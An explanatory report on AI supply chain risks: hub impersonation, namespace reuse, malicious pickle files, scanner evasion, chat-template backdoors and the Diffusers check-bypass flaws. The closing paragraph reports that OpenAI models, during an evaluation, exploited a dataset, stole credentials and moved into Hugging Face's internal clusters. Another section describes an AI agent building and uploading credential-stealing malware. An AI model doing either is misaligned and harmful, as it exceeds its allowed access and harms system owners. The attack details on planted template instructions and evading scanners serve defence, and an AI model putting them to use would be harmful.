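# Supply chain risks in AI: where models come from, what fine-tuning does to them, and whether providers and scanners can be trusted

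## What an AI system is built from and what its users take on trust

The supply chain of an AI system is everything its builders take from others: trained models, data, software libraries and hosted services, and the sites and companies that deliver them. Engineers have long used the phrase for the packages a program depends on. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have made the chain longer, and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists pre-trained models, training datasets, fine-tuning pipelines and prompt templates among its parts. A supply chain risk here is the chance that one of these parts does something its user did not expect, because somebody tampered with it or because nobody knew how it would behave.

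Most builders of AI systems rely heavily on other people's models, datasets and code. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced the dependencies of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 libraries. Of the models, 42.8% relied on other models. For models and datasets, the researchers could mostly follow only the links that uploaders had described, so the real chains may well be longer.

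US procurement law uses "supply chain risk" differently, as grounds for excluding a vendor from government contracts. Section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code (govinfo) defines it as the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy on or disrupt its use. In 2026 the Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a Californian judge had found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one, holding that the company's motives did not matter, according to *US Federal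 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still open two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it.

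### What a firm downloads

An insurer that wants software to read customers' letters and draft replies might start with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. It could then train the model further on old correspondence, add an open-source library to connect it to the mail system, and send the harder letters to a larger model that another company hosts.

The download comes from a model hub, a public site where people upload models for others to use. Hugging Face held more than 288,640 LLMs in October 2025, according to *BadTemplate* (2026), and several popular models had each passed ten million downloads. Every model has a repository, a folder that holds its weights, configuration, documentation and sometimes code.

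Nearly all of the download, by size, is weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model often has billions of them. The weights of one model in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, take up about 29 gigabytes. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, using the weights to turn the text so far into a prediction. Training sets the weights, without a programmer choosing any of the values. A computer shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with what came next, and shifts the weights slightly towards a better guess.

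The first and longest run of training, on a huge body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular use. Developers fine-tune base models on sample conversations to get chat models, and they add safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. All of this training changes the same weights, so the insurer receives no separate safety component that it could inspect, or lock before changing the rest.

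Programmers who use PyTorch, a common machine learning library, have traditionally saved model weights with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when opened. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a description of them. The Transformers library loads the safetensors version when the repository has one.

The configuration specifies how the weights are arranged, including the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Transformers uses it to build a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. Transformers includes the code for building well-known designs. The code for a custom design comes from the model's repository and runs on the insurer's machine if the insurer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Attackers can also exploit configuration files to run unauthorised code, as Ding, Fu and colleagues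 (2025) showed in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*. Their detection tool flagged thousands of suspicious repositories and configuration files on Hugging Face, though a flag does not confirm an attack.

The repository also holds a tokenizer, which splits input text into tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, each with a number. Someone who alters the tokenizer can change how a dangerous phrase reaches the model, even if the weights stay the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists this among the risks of downloaded models.

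The chat template, the least familiar of these parts, specifies how a program turns the list of messages in a conversation into one sequence of tokens. This is necessary because even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. The sequence includes control tokens that show who is speaking and where the reply should start, and these differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B labels each message with the speaker's role. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens, so publishers supply a template with the model.

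A template is a small program, usually written in Jinja. Besides inserting markers, it can add sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the customer's message. *BadTemplate* describes how someone who controls the template can add instructions that the user never sees. Such instructions are easier to miss in GGUF files, a widely used format for compressed models, because the template and the weights are in a single binary file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker therefore needs only a way to distribute an altered copy, and does not have to retrain the model.

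### What it adds, and what it rents

The insurer now fine-tunes the model. It has only a few thousand old letters, so it adds a public dataset of customer-service conversations. To save money, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones without changing them. Hubs also offer ready-made adapters. A malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour while leaving the base weights as the publisher released them, so checking only the base weights would not detect it.

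It can be hard to establish where a public dataset came from. Engineers use "provenance" to mean the record of who made a model or dataset, what they made it from, and what has changed since. Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications and found datasets mentioned directly in only 308. To find more, they used a language model to search the descriptions of the associated models, then confirmed its suggestions by hand. Models were somewhat better documented, with 2,008 of the applications linking to the ones they used.

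Libraries also have dependencies of their own. The applications in the same collection listed 6,089 library versions directly, and these required another 2,773 that no application had listed. One program for summarising news articles depended on more than 20 libraries, many of them with published critical flaws.

For the hard letters, the insurer uses a model it has not downloaded. It reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another over a network. Each request goes first to a router, an intermediary that forwards it to one of several inference providers, perhaps the cheapest or the least busy. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. The provider receives the text of the letter and returns a draft. At least two outside companies therefore handle each of these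 letters, and the insurer does not see the weights of either company's systems.

A good many people could alter these parts, some of them long after the insurer has finished testing.

| Part | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The publisher; anyone who uploads a modified copy; anyone who takes over the publisher's account |
| Tokenizer, configuration, chat template | The same people, with no need for any training |
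| Adapter | Its author, who may have no connection with the model's publisher |
| Library | Its maintainers, the maintainers of everything it depends on, and anyone who steals their credentials |
| Dataset | Its compilers, and the people who wrote the material they collected |
| Hosted model behind an API | The provider, at any time |
| Requests and answers in transit | The operator of the router |

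### How conventional software earns trust

The insurer did not write its library either. Much ordinary software consists of other people's code, and programmers have had decades to work out how to manage this.

An open-source library comes with source code that programmers can read. The insurer's own staff will not read much of it, but someone else may, and a line that copies passwords to an unknown address will look wrong to them. The library also lists its dependencies in a file with a standard format, so a program can follow the whole chain down to packages that depend on nothing else. Ma and colleagues found libraries relatively easy to trace for this reason, but for models and datasets they had to rely on descriptions written by users.

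The insurer can compare hashes to check that it is installing the package it intended to install. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the publisher's hash and the insurer's hash match, the two files are identical. A match doesn't show that the file was any good to begin with, and it is worthless if an attacker could replace the published hash along with the file.

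A signature deals with that second weakness. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a cryptographic proof for each release, and anyone can check that proof with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved this file and that the file has not changed since. The buyer still has to know whose key it is and trust that the owner has not lost control of it.

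Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or file hash, so that later changes are not picked up automatically. Model hubs support it too. Hugging Face keeps models in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, but its *Transformers documentation* gives "main" as the default version to load, which normally means the current state of the repository. If the insurer sets up a new server in six months without changing anything, it gets whatever the publisher has put there by then. It can instead give the commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one recorded state of the repository, and *Loading models* advises this for models that come with their own code. The drawback is that a pinned model does not get fixes until the user updates the pinned version.

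Even good software has flaws that need repair. When researchers find one, they usually report it, and it gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The maintainers publish a patch, and databases such as OSV.dev list the affected versions. Scanners automatically check a firm's installed files and dependencies against these lists and look for known patterns of malicious code. Ma and colleagues took 1,229 library vulnerabilities from OSV.dev. They found no comparable register for models, so they searched users' discussions and found 325 issues.

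The *Lifecycle* survey recommends carrying several security practices over to AI: signing files, checking hashes, scanning dependencies, listing each model's components, and loading anything from outside in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Hugging Face already scans every repository for malware, but it still advises users in its guide to take care with custom models.

### What the insurer has assumed

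By the time the first automatic reply goes out, the insurer has accepted ten things, most of them without deciding to.

1. The repository belongs to the organisation whose name is on it. The insurer recognised the name, and a lot of other people had downloaded the model.
2. Opening the file is safe. A model is a big table of numbers, and loading it should be no more dangerous than opening a photograph.
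3. A clean scan means a safe file.
4. The surrounding tools are sound. This covers the library, everything the library depends on, and the scanner, which is itself a program that the insurer installed from somewhere.
5. The weights are the ones the publisher made, and nobody has edited them on the way.
6. Tests show how the model behaves. If it handles several hundred trial letters well, it will handle the next hundred thousand in much the same way.
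7. Safety training survives fine-tuning. The downloaded model refused to help with fraud, so the version that has also studied insurance letters will refuse too.
8. Training data teaches only what it visibly contains. An employee who reads through the examples and finds nothing objectionable has seen everything that the model will learn from them.
9. The API serves the model it names, at full quality, today and next month.
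10. The answer arrives unaltered, and the letter reached the provider in the form in which the insurer sent it.

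## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter: names and popularity on Hugging Face

People who choose a model on Hugging Face mostly go by the account name, the description, and how many people seem to have used it. In May 2026 an attacker imitated all three well enough to get a fake OpenAI model to the top of the site's trending list.

OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model finds personal information in text and blacks it out, according to The Hacker News (2026). An insurer might use it on customers' letters before sending them to an outside company. OpenAI's repository was openai/privacy-filter. On Hugging Face, the part before the slash is the account and the part after it is the model. The attacker uploaded a repository with the same model name to an account called Open-OSS.

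HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI, gives a full account of the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It found that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The only real difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

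The script first ran decoy code with fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. Then a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led, after two further downloads, to an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to an attacker. This one took saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, along with Discord tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the script failed without any message. Because the command was stored on an outside site, the attacker could change it at any time without touching the repository. A scanner that inspected only the repository's files could examine the few lines that fetched the command, but not the infostealer.

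HiddenLayer published its first warning on 7 May, the day it found the malware, while the repository was still online and trending. Hugging Face's security team agreed that the repository broke the site's terms and removed it. By then, the repository had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

HiddenLayer also found six related repositories that another account, anthfu, had uploaded on 24 April. They were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Whoever was behind them had been active for about two weeks before the fake Privacy Filter drew attention.

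### What the downloads and likes were worth

HiddenLayer judged the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". It had decent evidence for this in the case of the likes. Of the 667 accounts behind them, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a surname and digits, and another 153 had names consisting of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspect accounts also followed anthfu.

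HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, which came in at about 13,500 an hour. A program can request the same file thousands of times, so the total doesn't show how many requests came from people. Even an accurate count of downloads by people would not give the number of victims, because downloading the repository did no harm unless the user also ran the script on Windows.

Fake numbers can still bring in real visitors, because people use a trending list to decide what to try. They also seem to be easy to produce. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that offered fake tools for the game Roblox and peaked on 29 and 30 November 2026. The attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to put up 3,501 Spaces, the demonstration pages that Hugging Face hosts. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub, the main site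 for sharing source code, where the attackers' accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, the equivalent of likes. Most of the Hugging Face accounts had been registered the year before, so the age of an account is weak evidence too. The security company JFrog, which found the campaign, thinks the attackers expect to lose their pages within a couple of days and prepare the next batch in the meantime.

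The simplest way to avoid the fake Privacy Filter was to start from OpenAI's own account page, which led to the real model, openai/privacy-filter, and not to the copy. A link from a model's page to a genuine OpenAI document doesn't show that the model is OpenAI's, because anyone can add one. A programmer who opened the script could have noticed that it switched off a security check and passed text from a website to the Windows command line, which no model needs in order to load. A signature from OpenAI would also have helped if users had looked for one.

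### Names that change hands

Checking the account name works only while the same people hold that name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls model namespace reuse. It found that after a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again.

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a model as lab/summariser and later closes its account. An application that fetches lab/summariser by name stops working. A stranger then registers "lab" and uploads a different model as "summariser". The application starts working again with the stranger's files, without any change to its code. An attacker can exploit the old name of a transferred model in a similar way. SC Media pointed out that this may arouse less suspicion because there is no gap in service.

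The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large catalogues from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models on rented machines. In Vertex AI, they found a model still listed as verified although the Hugging Face account behind it no longer existed, which made the label misleading. They registered the account name and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a connection back to their own servers. SecurityWeek reported that when Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment it ran in.

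Google now checks its catalogue daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts. These checks don't protect the thousands of open-source projects in which Unit 42 found the same weakness. Their maintainers would have to search their own code for the names of deleted accounts or pin each model to a commit hash. Pinning works well against this attack because the attacker's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails.

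Names can also collide by accident. The security company Checkmarx noticed that the account name "checkpoints" was available on Hugging Face. Many programmers save fine-tuned models in a folder with that name, and some loading functions accept either a local folder or a name on the hub. If the folder is missing, such a function may look on the hub instead and load a stranger's model. Checkmarx registered this name and others to keep them from attackers. Hugging Face locked Checkmarx's account for breaking the terms of service, then restored it.

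### Names that look alike

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that differs from a well-known one by a few letters and waits for people to mistype or misread it. Attackers have long done this on package sites such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. HiddenLayer described the fake Privacy Filter as typosquatting. It also found that one of the attacker's web addresses had served malware linked to a typosquat on npm, and it thinks the two campaigns may be connected.

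Still, "Open-OSS" is an unlikely typo for "openai". Ignoring capitals, the two names are four single-character edits apart, while many past typosquats were within two edits of their targets. *TypoSmart* (2025) contrasts the single names on PyPI, such as "requests", with the two-part names on Hugging Face. A two-part name lets an attacker copy one half exactly and choose something plausible for the other. A tool that compared only the model names would have found them identical, which is normal on a site where people constantly upload their own versions of other people's models.

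Small differences in a name are also poor evidence of typosquatting among models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that such changes, which are suspicious among ordinary packages, are part of the normal naming convention for models. A filter strict enough to stop anthfu's "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF" would probably also stop many legitimate models. When the paper appeared, its researchers could not point to any typosquatting incident on Hugging Face.

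Two years later, researchers at two Chinese universities compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones and reported 1,574 "potentially malicious" squatting models. They evidently used the phrase for any model whose name fitted a squatting pattern, because only 10.4% of the 1,574, about 160 models, showed suspicious and harmful characteristics. They also examined 127,011 organisations and found 302 with squatting patterns, of which 4.8%, or around 15, showed explicit malicious intent. The problem looked worse among datasets, where they found 625 cases, and 42.2% of a sample of these showed signs of deliberate impersonation.

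These figures could be too low as well as too high. A comparison with the 100 most downloaded models would probably miss a fake of a model released only two weeks earlier, as Privacy Filter had been. Repositories that actually carry malware seem to be rare. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a search of 3.27 million repositories in November 2026 found five.

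### An attacker that robbed itself

An attacker can abandon a name and take another within hours, and a program can now do most of that work. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a credential stealer under the name llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which made it look like a version of one of Meta's small Llama models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

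JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the files. The agent belonged to ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (security staff attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In ARTEX, a person sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups and financially motivated criminals use ARTEX in real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Nobody has identified the person who directed this agent.

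The stealer first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine used to make it. As designed, it collected the machine's secrets and posted them to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog could therefore read the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, and learned that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The agent then uploaded nine malformed test repositories. Five hours after the first model, the account, now under a new name, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights, only code that would run for users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face showed no warning. The code searched for files and settings that seem to belong to one system for serving models, so the agent may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

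Both models sent stolen data to Hugging Face itself, using a key in their code. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described a similar case in April, when the operator of a malicious npm package began storing stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. This suits attackers because many firms already let their servers connect to the site to fetch models, so uploads may not stand out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from writing to it.

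### Hugging Face's countermeasures

The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list despite the site's malware scan. The November model had no weight files for a scanner to flag.

The site can also verify organisations, which then display a badge. The security company Protect AI describes verification as one answer to accounts that impersonate reputable sources. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or 3.19%. A missing badge was therefore very weak evidence that an account was fake, since most honest organisations had none either. The share may well be higher now. A badge is most useful for a company as well known as OpenAI, because a user who has seen it on the real account has some reason to wonder why Open-OSS lacks one.

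Hugging Face acts quickly once somebody reports a fake, and it also disabled the Roblox pages. But in these cases outside security companies found the fakes, and removing a page doesn't help people who have already used it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the Privacy Filter script on Windows to wipe the machine and then change every password and key stored on it. Even accounts with two-factor login were at risk, because the infostealer took the cookies that keep users logged in.

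## The nullifAI models: files that run code and the scanners that check them

The fake Privacy Filter harmed only people who ran its script. A malicious pickle file can harm people who only load the model, because the program that loads the file follows instructions written by the file's author.

Suppose a Python program has to save a date, 24 November 2026. It could write the three numbers to a text file, but any program reading the file would have to be written to treat them as a date. Pickle instead saves directions for rebuilding the object. In effect, the directions are to find the function that makes dates in Python's standard library, take the values 2026, 11 and 24, call the function with them, and hand over the result. When someone opens the file, a small interpreter built into Python carries out these directions in order.

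The interpreter does not check that the function makes dates. The file can name almost any function on the machine, including one that deletes files or runs operating-system commands, and the interpreter will call it with the values in the file. ReversingLabs, a security company, demonstrated this with a harmless pickle file that, when loaded, created a text file and wrote a line into it.

Pickle is convenient for machine learning because it can save almost any Python object, and a model often contains many kinds. Security researchers had been publicising the danger since 2011, but PyTorch still made pickle its official format in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model.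 Repositories that offered only pickle were together downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

### Two models that the scanner missed

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. The code checked the machine's operating system, then opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands remotely.

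PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in the ZIP format. These two were packed in 7z, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan, the tool that Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, did not flag them. The 7z format also made the files less effective as a trap, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them.

The pickle files inside were also broken. The malicious instructions came first, and the rest of the file became invalid soon afterwards. To test how a scanner handled this, ReversingLabs damaged its harmless demonstration file by one byte near the end. Picklescan had flagged the intact version, but on the damaged one it reported an error and gave no warning about dangerous functions. Python opened the same damaged file and created the text file before it reached the bad byte and stopped. Picklescan had checked that the whole file was valid before looking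 for anything dangerous, while Python ran each instruction as it read it.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to look for threats in broken files too. Screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

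ReversingLabs did not identify who made the nullifAI models. The models did not imitate a popular one, and the company thought they looked like a test of a new method. Help Net Security mentions signs that security researchers made them. But researchers at JFrog pointed out that security researchers usually upload harmless demonstrations, and these models would have given a stranger control of the machine. Criminals certainly use the pickle format too. Rapid7 found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that installed remote-access trojans, which let an attacker operate a computer from afar.

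### How scanners read a model file

Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them and try to make them safer. It chose the last option, which makes its scanners important.

Most model scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it. A static scanner turns a pickle file into a list of instructions and finds the functions the file would call. It then flags any that are on a denylist, such as Python's `exec`, which runs whatever text it receives as code, or any that are missing from an allowlist, depending on which kind of list it uses. A dynamic scanner loads the model in a sandbox and monitors the model's requests to the operating system, such as to start another program or open a network connection.

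A denylist covers only the functions someone thought to add. Many ordinary library functions call a dangerous one internally, so an attacker can often find a substitute for a forbidden function. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use in Python's own modules and popular libraries. Even the best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

Allowlists tend to produce false alarms, because new libraries constantly need functions that nobody has approved yet. Hugging Face's version of Picklescan uses both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither, which can be hard. Kellas and colleagues describe a model from the flair library that finds names in English text and has been downloaded over a million times. Its Hugging Face page warned that some of its functions needed attention. The researchers had to go through the model's instructions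 and then read flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

In the nullifAI case, the scanner and the loading program read the same file differently, a problem that better lists would not have fixed. Pickle data can sit inside many kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner has to unpack each of them exactly as the loading program would. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes through which five common libraries load pickle data. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of these routes completely. The team also found nine ways to make a scanner stop or crash, seven of which worked on every scanner.

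Scanners improve slowly after such reports. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested 57 sample files based on substitute functions from the 2025 study, and the open-source version of Picklescan caught seven.

A scan may also come too late. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a tiny pickle file that was disguised as a language model and downloaded 108 times in three days. When halaali198 found it, each of Hugging Face's scanners had either passed it or not yet scanned it. This is one pseudonymous person's account, and nobody else seems to have confirmed it.

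### What the tests measured

*ShadowPickle*, published in July 2026, has the more alarming headline figures. Pradhan and colleagues made three malicious versions of each of 1,000 popular, harmless models, inserting the malicious code in a different way each time. They ran these 3,000 models and 3,000 ordinary ones through five open-source tools. The strongest variant escaped detection in 63% of the tests.

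The five tools' results behind that average varied widely. Picklescan and ModelScan, another static scanner, caught none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, caught all of them but also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 ordinary models. An insurer that rejected every model Fickling flagged could use almost no pickle models. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, did best, catching 2,681 malicious models and raising no false alarms. PyTorch's restricted loader, the fifth tool, blocks unapproved functions as it opens a file. It stopped every example of the two weaker variants but only 39 of the 1,000 examples of the strongest.

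The paper also claims that its attack evaded ten scanners and four model hubs, but Hugging Face was the only hub that scanned the upload. OpenCSG did not scan it, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models. Hugging Face runs the other five scanners on uploads, and the researchers tested these with only a handful of examples because uploading thousands of malicious models would have been dangerous. The strongest variant passed all five, while Picklescan marked the other two variants as suspicious.

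All three variants also depend on something the victim installs or downloads alongside the model, and the strongest requires a software package made by the attacker. Such a package can do harm whatever the model file contains. Some repositories do list packages that users must install. The researchers found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%. A scanner that examines only the model file cannot determine whether those packages are safe.

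In *ShadowPickle*, every scanner either flagged a model or passed it. In *BEYOND F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) looked at how often a scanner reaches no verdict. The eBay researchers built 170 test files, mostly pickle or PyTorch, and sorted them into 145 families so that renamed copies would not count twice. Of these families, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten were deliberately malformed and had no correct verdict.

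ModelScan scored 100% on the usual measures of accuracy, which count only the files it judged. It reached no verdict on 78 of the 145 families, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A firm that treated no verdict as a clean result would have let those 48 through.

ModelAudit, a newer scanner, reached a verdict on all 135 labelled families and caught all 70 malicious ones. But it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, so it did only slightly better than a program that flags every file. Adding the other scanners did not help, because they found nothing new and could not cancel ModelAudit's false alarms. The harmless files it flagged did use pickle features that can run code, which a cautious firm might want to know.

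The study's counts suggest that a firm would use ModelScan better by accepting only the files that ModelScan positively clears. That rule would have blocked all 70 malicious families and just 20 of the 65 harmless ones. Applied to Picklescan, it would also have stopped the damaged file in ReversingLabs's test, because Picklescan reported an error on that file. These were all synthetic files, though, and the proportions could be quite different among real models.

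A scanner is also one more program to trust, as attackers proved when they compromised the security scanner Trivy.

### Safer formats and stricter loaders

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids most of this because its files give the loader no functions to call. Independent auditors have examined it. However, older models have to be converted, which can cause compatibility problems, and anything besides weights has to go into another file. Safetensors also doesn't prevent hidden behaviour in the weights themselves, and file scanners don't look for it.

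A repository that offers a safetensors model may still contain pickle files. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version in the repository. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file containing the training settings. The insurer can leave these pickle files unopened, as long as its software doesn't open them either.

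For models that exist only as pickle files, restricted loading is the main alternative. PyTorch's restricted loader calls only functions on an allowlist. The same program checks the file and loads it, so a damaged file cannot be harmless when checked but dangerous when loaded. Restricted loading has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6.

PyTorch's restricted loader also rejects many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219, or 15.4%, contained a model that the loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some library maintainers work around this by turning the protection off in their own code. Flair does this, so anyone who loads a Flair model in the documented way loses PyTorch's default protection without changing any setting.

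Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to reject fewer harmless models. Rebuilding a harmless model made with a particular library requires only certain functions. PickleBall reads the library's source code to work out which ones, then blocks all others as the file loads. It replaces each blocked function with a dummy and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This avoids rejecting models over leftover training records, which many models contain but don't need in order to run.

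The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, using 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models allowed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. The test therefore included very little malware of the kind that earlier scans would miss, so its results probably overstate how well scanners work. Even so, ModelTracer missed almost half of the malicious models, largely because it did not treat reading or writing files as a sign that a model was malicious.

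The 201 harmless models that PickleBall loaded were 79.8% of those tested, and the failures were concentrated in a few libraries. It loaded every model for 11 of the 16 libraries, but only 15 of 51 for YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Loading took only 1.75% longer in the median case. In principle, an attacker could still combine permitted functions to do damage, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their later tests because someone has to specify which library each model needs, so its performance against *ShadowPickle* is unknown.

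### The Diffusers flaws

Custom code can still reach a safetensors user from elsewhere in the repository. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, is supposed to refuse such code, as Transformers does, unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described several ways around that refusal, so a repository could run an attacker's code even if all its weights were clean safetensors files. Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads at the time, according to The Hacker News.

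Diffusers handled a model in two steps. In the first, it downloaded the configuration, checked whether the model would run code from its repository, and fetched the remaining files. In the second, it read the configuration again from the local disk, decided which code the model needed, and loaded that code. Only the first step included this check, so an attacker had to find code that the check would miss and the second step would load.

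One flaw arose because the checking and loading steps used different rules to recognise custom code. The loading step treated a file in the repository with one particular name as custom code, but the check did not. The attacker could leave the configuration unchanged, and the model would still generate pictures normally, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

A second group of flaws came from features that the check did not cover. Diffusers let users take a model from one repository and its custom code from another, but the check looked for code only in the first, found none, and allowed loading to continue. If the model was already in a folder on the user's machine, Diffusers skipped the download step, which included the check.

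Another flaw arose because Diffusers fetched the configuration and the other files in separate requests, each of which took the newest version of the repository. In the researchers' tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds between the requests to swap in a malicious version. An attacker couldn't reliably target a particular user this way, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make the swap and undo it until it caught some downloads between requests. Pinning the model to a commit hash prevents this because both requests then fetch the same version.

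Zaban and Shani classify all the flaws as "time-of-check to time-of-use", the usual name for a gap between checking something and using it, but only the last one depends on timing. According to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2026), the second group arose because the check was in the download function and the code was loaded elsewhere.

The researchers reported two of the flaws on 19 March. At the end of April, Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0, which moved the check to where the code loads. A firm that had pinned Diffusers itself to an older version would not have received the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, the US government's record of the file-name flaw, lists version 0.37.0 as vulnerable.

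Transformers, the library the insurer uses, has a similar weakness. If a user has agreed to run a repository's code, some loading functions can fetch a newer version of that code than the one the configuration came from. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

Datasets can also carry code. Zaban and Shani recount that earlier in July a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system. The intruder ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that its models had done this during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

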